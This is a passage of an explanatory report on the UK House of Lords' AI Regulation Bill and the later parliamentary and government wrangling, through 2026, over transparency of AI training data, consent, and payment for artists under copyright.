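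Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, wanted existing regulators to have the means to hold technology firms to account, rather than a new Authority. She feared that extensive rules would protect the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. Ranger thought the Authority's long list of functions would take "vast cross-cutting capability and resources". The bill contained nothing about a budget, although clause 8 would have allowed ministers to charge fees. Ranger still expected that the country would eventually need some public body to give guidance on AI.

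Camrose wanted the government's non-statutory central function to start inside his department, but did not rule out moving it elsewhere once its role was clearer.

Artists had a particular reason to doubt the government's plan, because it relied on existing regulators and copyright does not really have one. The Intellectual Property Office advises ministers and registers patents, trade marks and designs, but it can't fine an AI company for copying pictures. Lord Young of Cookham complained that he had looked for a list of all the regulators and never found one. He said that if only one part of the bill survived, it should be the Authority's duty to look for gaps between regulators. Copyright would have been an obvious gap to report, although the Authority could not have filled it.

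Artists did not necessarily need the Authority. Stowell, for example, thought the government should endorse the principles behind copyright and then update the legislation. A copyright law could make developers publish searchable records, which artists could use to enforce their own rights in court. The case for an Authority is stronger if the records stay confidential, because someone trustworthy has to read them on the artists' behalf. Holmes continued to link the Authority with copyright. In June 2025, Verdict reported, he was calling for a "small, perfectly formed UK AI authority" to address AI and copyright.

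### An illustrator with 200 pictures

Suppose a British illustrator has 200 pictures online, 120 on a personal website and 80 on the sites of publishers and clients. An American developer copies them all in the United States, trains an image generator on them and sells subscriptions in Britain. Suppose also that Parliament had passed the bill and ministers had made every regulation it called for.

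The illustrator would first have to show that clause 5 applied to the developer. Clause 9 made the Act law throughout the UK, but that does not settle whether it covers what a company does in California. British courts generally presume that an Act does not cover foreigners' conduct abroad unless Parliament clearly provides otherwise, and clause 5 does not. The developer could therefore argue that it did not have to provide a record or obtain consent. It would find the labelling duty harder to avoid because it supplies a service to British customers. The EU avoided the problem by applying its summary duty to models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained.

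If the regulations did apply to the developer, it would send the Authority a training record that included the 200 pictures. Nobody would have to tell the illustrator that the pictures were in the record, and the illustrator could not demand to see it.

Under opt-in, the developer should have asked permission before copying any of the 200 pictures, and left them out if it got no answer. Under opt-out, the illustrator might have protected 120 of them by blocking crawlers from the personal website. Protecting the other 80 would have depended on publishers and clients doing the same, unless the regulations let artists object in some other way.

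An auditor might discover that the illustrator's consent was missing, but probably not by sampling. If the training set were the size of LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion images, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in 29,000 chance of including any of the illustrator's pictures. The auditor could still find that consent was generally missing. Ministers might then have fined the company, if they had created a penalty for failing to obtain consent.

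None of this would have brought the illustrator credit or payment, and the bill did not require a developer to withdraw or retrain a model built without consent. The illustrator could have been paid only through a licence the developer chose to offer or a lawsuit over the copying, most likely in an American court.

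## How the bill fared, and what became of its copyright demands

Nobody put Freyberg's payment clause to the House. Holmes had introduced the bill on 22 November 2023, and after the debate of 22 March 2024 it should have gone to a committee, where peers examine a bill line by line and can amend it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records that on 24 April Holmes told the Lords nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak in committee, and peers agreed to skip the stage. Freyberg or Baroness Twycross, who had also called for payment, could have tabled a clause in the intervening month. Peers who like a private member's bill often hold back their amendments because a committee stage uses up time that such a bill rarely has, which may explain why nobody acted. The Lords then passed the bill with the same gap Freyberg had complained about.

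The third reading on 10 May took 13 minutes, and Freyberg did not speak. The only change was a "privilege amendment", a standard statement that a bill imposes no charge on public funds. The Lords add it out of respect for the Commons' control of taxation and spending, and the Commons later remove it.

Viscount Camrose told peers that the government did "not support the Bill", though it was not ruling out future legislation. He said that since March, regulators had published updates on their AI work, his department had set up a team to monitor risks, and up to £2 million was going to an advice service for AI firms. In March he had promised an update on copyright "soon", but his list did not include one. Lord Empey complained that the government was losing momentum, according to Parallel Parliament.

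The bill then went to the Commons, where it needed an MP to take it up. Private members' bills from the Lords get very little time there. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2023-24*, they go no further unless they pass second reading without a debate, which any MP can block. Holmes's bill never reached second reading. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called a general election on 22 May, and the bill fell when the parliamentary session ended two days later, before Parliament was dissolved on 30 May. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, a parliamentary tracking page, marks the Commons stages as "not yet reached".

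### Labour's promises and its record

Lord Leong, speaking for Labour on 10 May, said that a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation". He welcomed the principles behind Holmes's bill, but most of the dangers he described came from the most powerful models, which he thought could spread misinformation or help terrorists build weapons. He did not mention copyright, though Twycross, also speaking for Labour, had said seven weeks earlier that developers should seek creators' permission, pay them and credit them.

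Labour won the election in July 2024 and set up the Regulatory Innovation Office that Leong had promised, but the office helps new technologies through regulation faster and does not regulate AI. The binding regulation did not follow. Westminster Brief records that in June 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government was "looking at the case for more comprehensive AI legislation", and the Conservative front bench complained that the planned AI bill had been delayed by at least a year. That bill had still not appeared in December 2026.

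In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright, and its preferred option was close to the opposite of what Twycross had said about permission. This was a new exception that would have let developers train commercial models on works they could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out. Developers would also have had to disclose more about their sources. Artists who opted out could still have negotiated a fee, but those who said nothing would have lost the right to be asked and any bargaining power. The consultation drew about 11,500 responses. The government started badly and then delayed for a long time, but it never legislated for the exception, so it did not take any rights away.

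### Holmes's second bill

Holmes tried again on 4 March 2025 with a bill of the same name, which also proposed an AI Authority. At first reading, which is a formality, Holmes declared an interest as an adviser to a technology company, and the House ordered the bill to be printed.

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* gives 4 March 2025 as the date of the last activity on the second bill, although the session ran for almost 14 more months. The first bill had passed the Lords in less than six months, but the second was never debated and lapsed when the session ended in April 2026. There is no sign that Holmes has brought it back in the 2026–27 session.

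### Freyberg and the data bill

Freyberg had meanwhile moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was more promising because it was the government's own. Ministers wanted it to pass and had to respond to whatever peers added to it. The bill covered subjects including data protection and a map of underground pipes and cables, but as introduced it did nothing about AI training and copyright. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher and film director, led the attempt to change that.

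Freyberg spoke at second reading on 19 November 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *1 Lord Freyberg debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2024), he complained that AI could instantly produce works in an artist's distinctive style without credit or payment, and asked for a system that let creators license their work "for a fair fee". He also objected that the bill would loosen the rules on telling people when researchers use their personal data, while broadening "research" to include commercial work.

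On 28 January 2025 Freyberg offered a compromise on training records. Technology companies had said that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and he accepted that they had a legitimate business interest. He suggested, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, that developers could show the records in confidence to creators' representatives, who would use them to arrange licences. This was more practical than his 2024 request for a record of every work, because it identified who would read the record on artists' behalf. DACS, of which he declared himself a member, would be an obvious candidate for that role. He also asked the minister to confirm that transparency would not depend on accepting an opt-out.

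The amendments had support from Camrose, who had defended the Conservative government's caution in 2024 but was now in opposition and had tabled copyright amendments of his own.

Freyberg gave his most detailed argument on 12 May 2025, when he disputed the claim that disclosing training data was technically unfeasible. His example was LAION, a public image collection he had not mentioned in 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* quotes him as saying that LAION "already meticulously documents over 5 billion images", and that companies run services which search it for a particular owner's pictures. This is a good answer to the objection that disclosure at that scale is impossible. Matching every picture to its owner would still be hard, but developers may not need to do so if artists can search the list themselves.

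Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had objected instead that the amendments would hurt British start-ups and spare the large American companies. Freyberg replied that transparency would "level the playing field" for innovative British companies, but he didn't say what it would cost them. The year before, in March 2024, he had told the House that the legal position on training was unclear. Now he called what AI companies were doing "theft on an industrial scale", though no British court has ruled that it is theft.

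The Lords passed transparency amendments by large majorities, and the Commons kept removing them, an exchange known as ping-pong. According to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked MPs on 22 May to reject Lords amendment 49D, on the transparency of copyright works used in AI models. Ministers had also relied on financial privilege, the convention that the Commons has the last word on public money. Several peers thought they were using it to avoid the argument.

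By 2 June, AI and copyright was the only issue left on the bill. Freyberg told the Lords that day, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), that 31 American states had passed AI laws and that this showed transparency did not stifle innovation. He did not say how many of those laws concerned training data, so the figure is weak evidence. He described the latest amendment as demanding "transparency alone: no new law, no regulatory burden", but a duty to disclose would have been both, however light. His demands had still narrowed since 2024, when he had also wanted payment, credit, labels and redress.

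Freyberg last spoke on the bill on 11 June. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, had proposed that AI firms publish a statement of the copyright works they used and how they obtained them. Works they had licensed would be exempt, so a developer could keep its sources private by paying for them. Freyberg pointed out that regulations already require businesses that use copyright works to report that use to collecting societies, and said the amendment "would simply extend this proven principle to AI companies". The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because those reports mainly help societies share out money from users who have licences, whereas Berkeley's statement was aimed at developers who had none.

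Berkeley withdrew the amendment without a vote. Peers had by then spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on the last four rounds of ping-pong, and Kidron had indicated that she would not vote that evening. The government had made some concessions, promising an economic impact assessment, a progress statement within six months of the bill becoming law and a full report within nine, but the campaign had not won artists any right to information. The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, said the government's plans would give copyright holders as much protection as possible "via transparency, enforcement and remuneration".

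### Copyright policy in 2026

That report was due by 18 March 2026. Earlier that month the Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its own, which is summarised in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). The committee wanted a "licensing-first" approach, in which the government would rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out and tell commercial developers in Britain that it expected them to get licences. It thought the EU's summaries of training data were too general for owners to find out whether a developer had used their work. As a possible compromise, developers could disclose the details to a regulator in confidence, and rights holders could then ask the regulator whether their works were included. Clause 5 of Holmes's bill provided for the confidential record but gave artists no way to ask about it.

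The government's report dropped the opt-out as its preferred option but put nothing in its place. It concluded that more work was needed before ministers chose a long-term approach. On five of Freyberg's demands, the two positions were:

| Demand | Lords committee, March 2026 | Government since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | A legal duty to disclose in detail | Reviewing best practice; a legal duty remains possible |
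| Consent | Rule out an opt-out exception | No longer prefers an opt-out; no decision |
| Labels | Visible labels; consider legislation | A taskforce to develop proposals |
| Payment | Support licensing; consider equitable remuneration | Monitoring the licensing market |
| Redress | Strengthen enforcement | Studying how transparency could help enforcement |

Equitable remuneration would matter most to the artists Freyberg described. It usually gives artists a right to a fair share of the income when their work is used, even if somebody else controls the copyright, so a publisher that licensed an illustrator's pictures to an AI company would have to share the money with the illustrator. The committee asked the government only to consider equitable remuneration, but it also wanted protection against imitation "in the style of" an artist, which goes further than anything in Holmes's bill.

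Freyberg's membership of the Lords ended on 29 April 2026, six weeks after the government's report, when the law removing the remaining hereditary peers took effect. This left DACS with one fewer member in the House while the government was still deciding whether to legislate.

A petition published the same day asked for the searchable record he had wanted. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. It gathered more than the 10,000 signatures that oblige the government to reply. The government responded on 27 August 2026 that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights", but that officials were still considering what information would be useful and what developers could reasonably provide. Ministers, who had been publicly weighing the question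 for 20 months, would consider a legal duty as part of that work.

Even the responsible minister was hard to identify, because a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had reorganised the departments in the summer. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, on 13 October. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked six questions, the first of which was who was now in charge of AI and copyright. She also asked about the labelling taskforce, whose interim report was due that autumn, about help with collective licensing for independent creators, and about a consultation on digital replicas that the government had planned for the summer. She wanted answers by 30 October. No reply has appeared. The August response to the petition came from the Department for Business, Innovation,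 Science and Trade, which suggests that this department, not Murray, now handles at least part of the subject.

### A regulator in 2026

Holmes's idea of an AI Authority found new support from a committee of MPs and peers. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee found, much as Holmes had argued in 2024, that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" and that gaps in regulation leave people without redress. But it wanted a much stronger regulator than Holmes had proposed, and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that a single regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and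 the right to a remedy, so an artist would benefit from its plan mostly through better redress.

The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Conservatives had given Holmes the same answer, which does little to help artists. Ten days later, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before an AI bill. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on them in November 2027. The principles would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation of risks, and steering the technology towards beneficial uses, but not payment for creators.

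On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law on the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds feared Britain might lose access to these models. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds was talking about safety, but a copyright law would raise the same question if it covered models trained abroad. The Lords committee had already accepted part of the concern. It wanted transparency rules that gave companies as little reason as possible to delay releasing models in Britain or to move training overseas.
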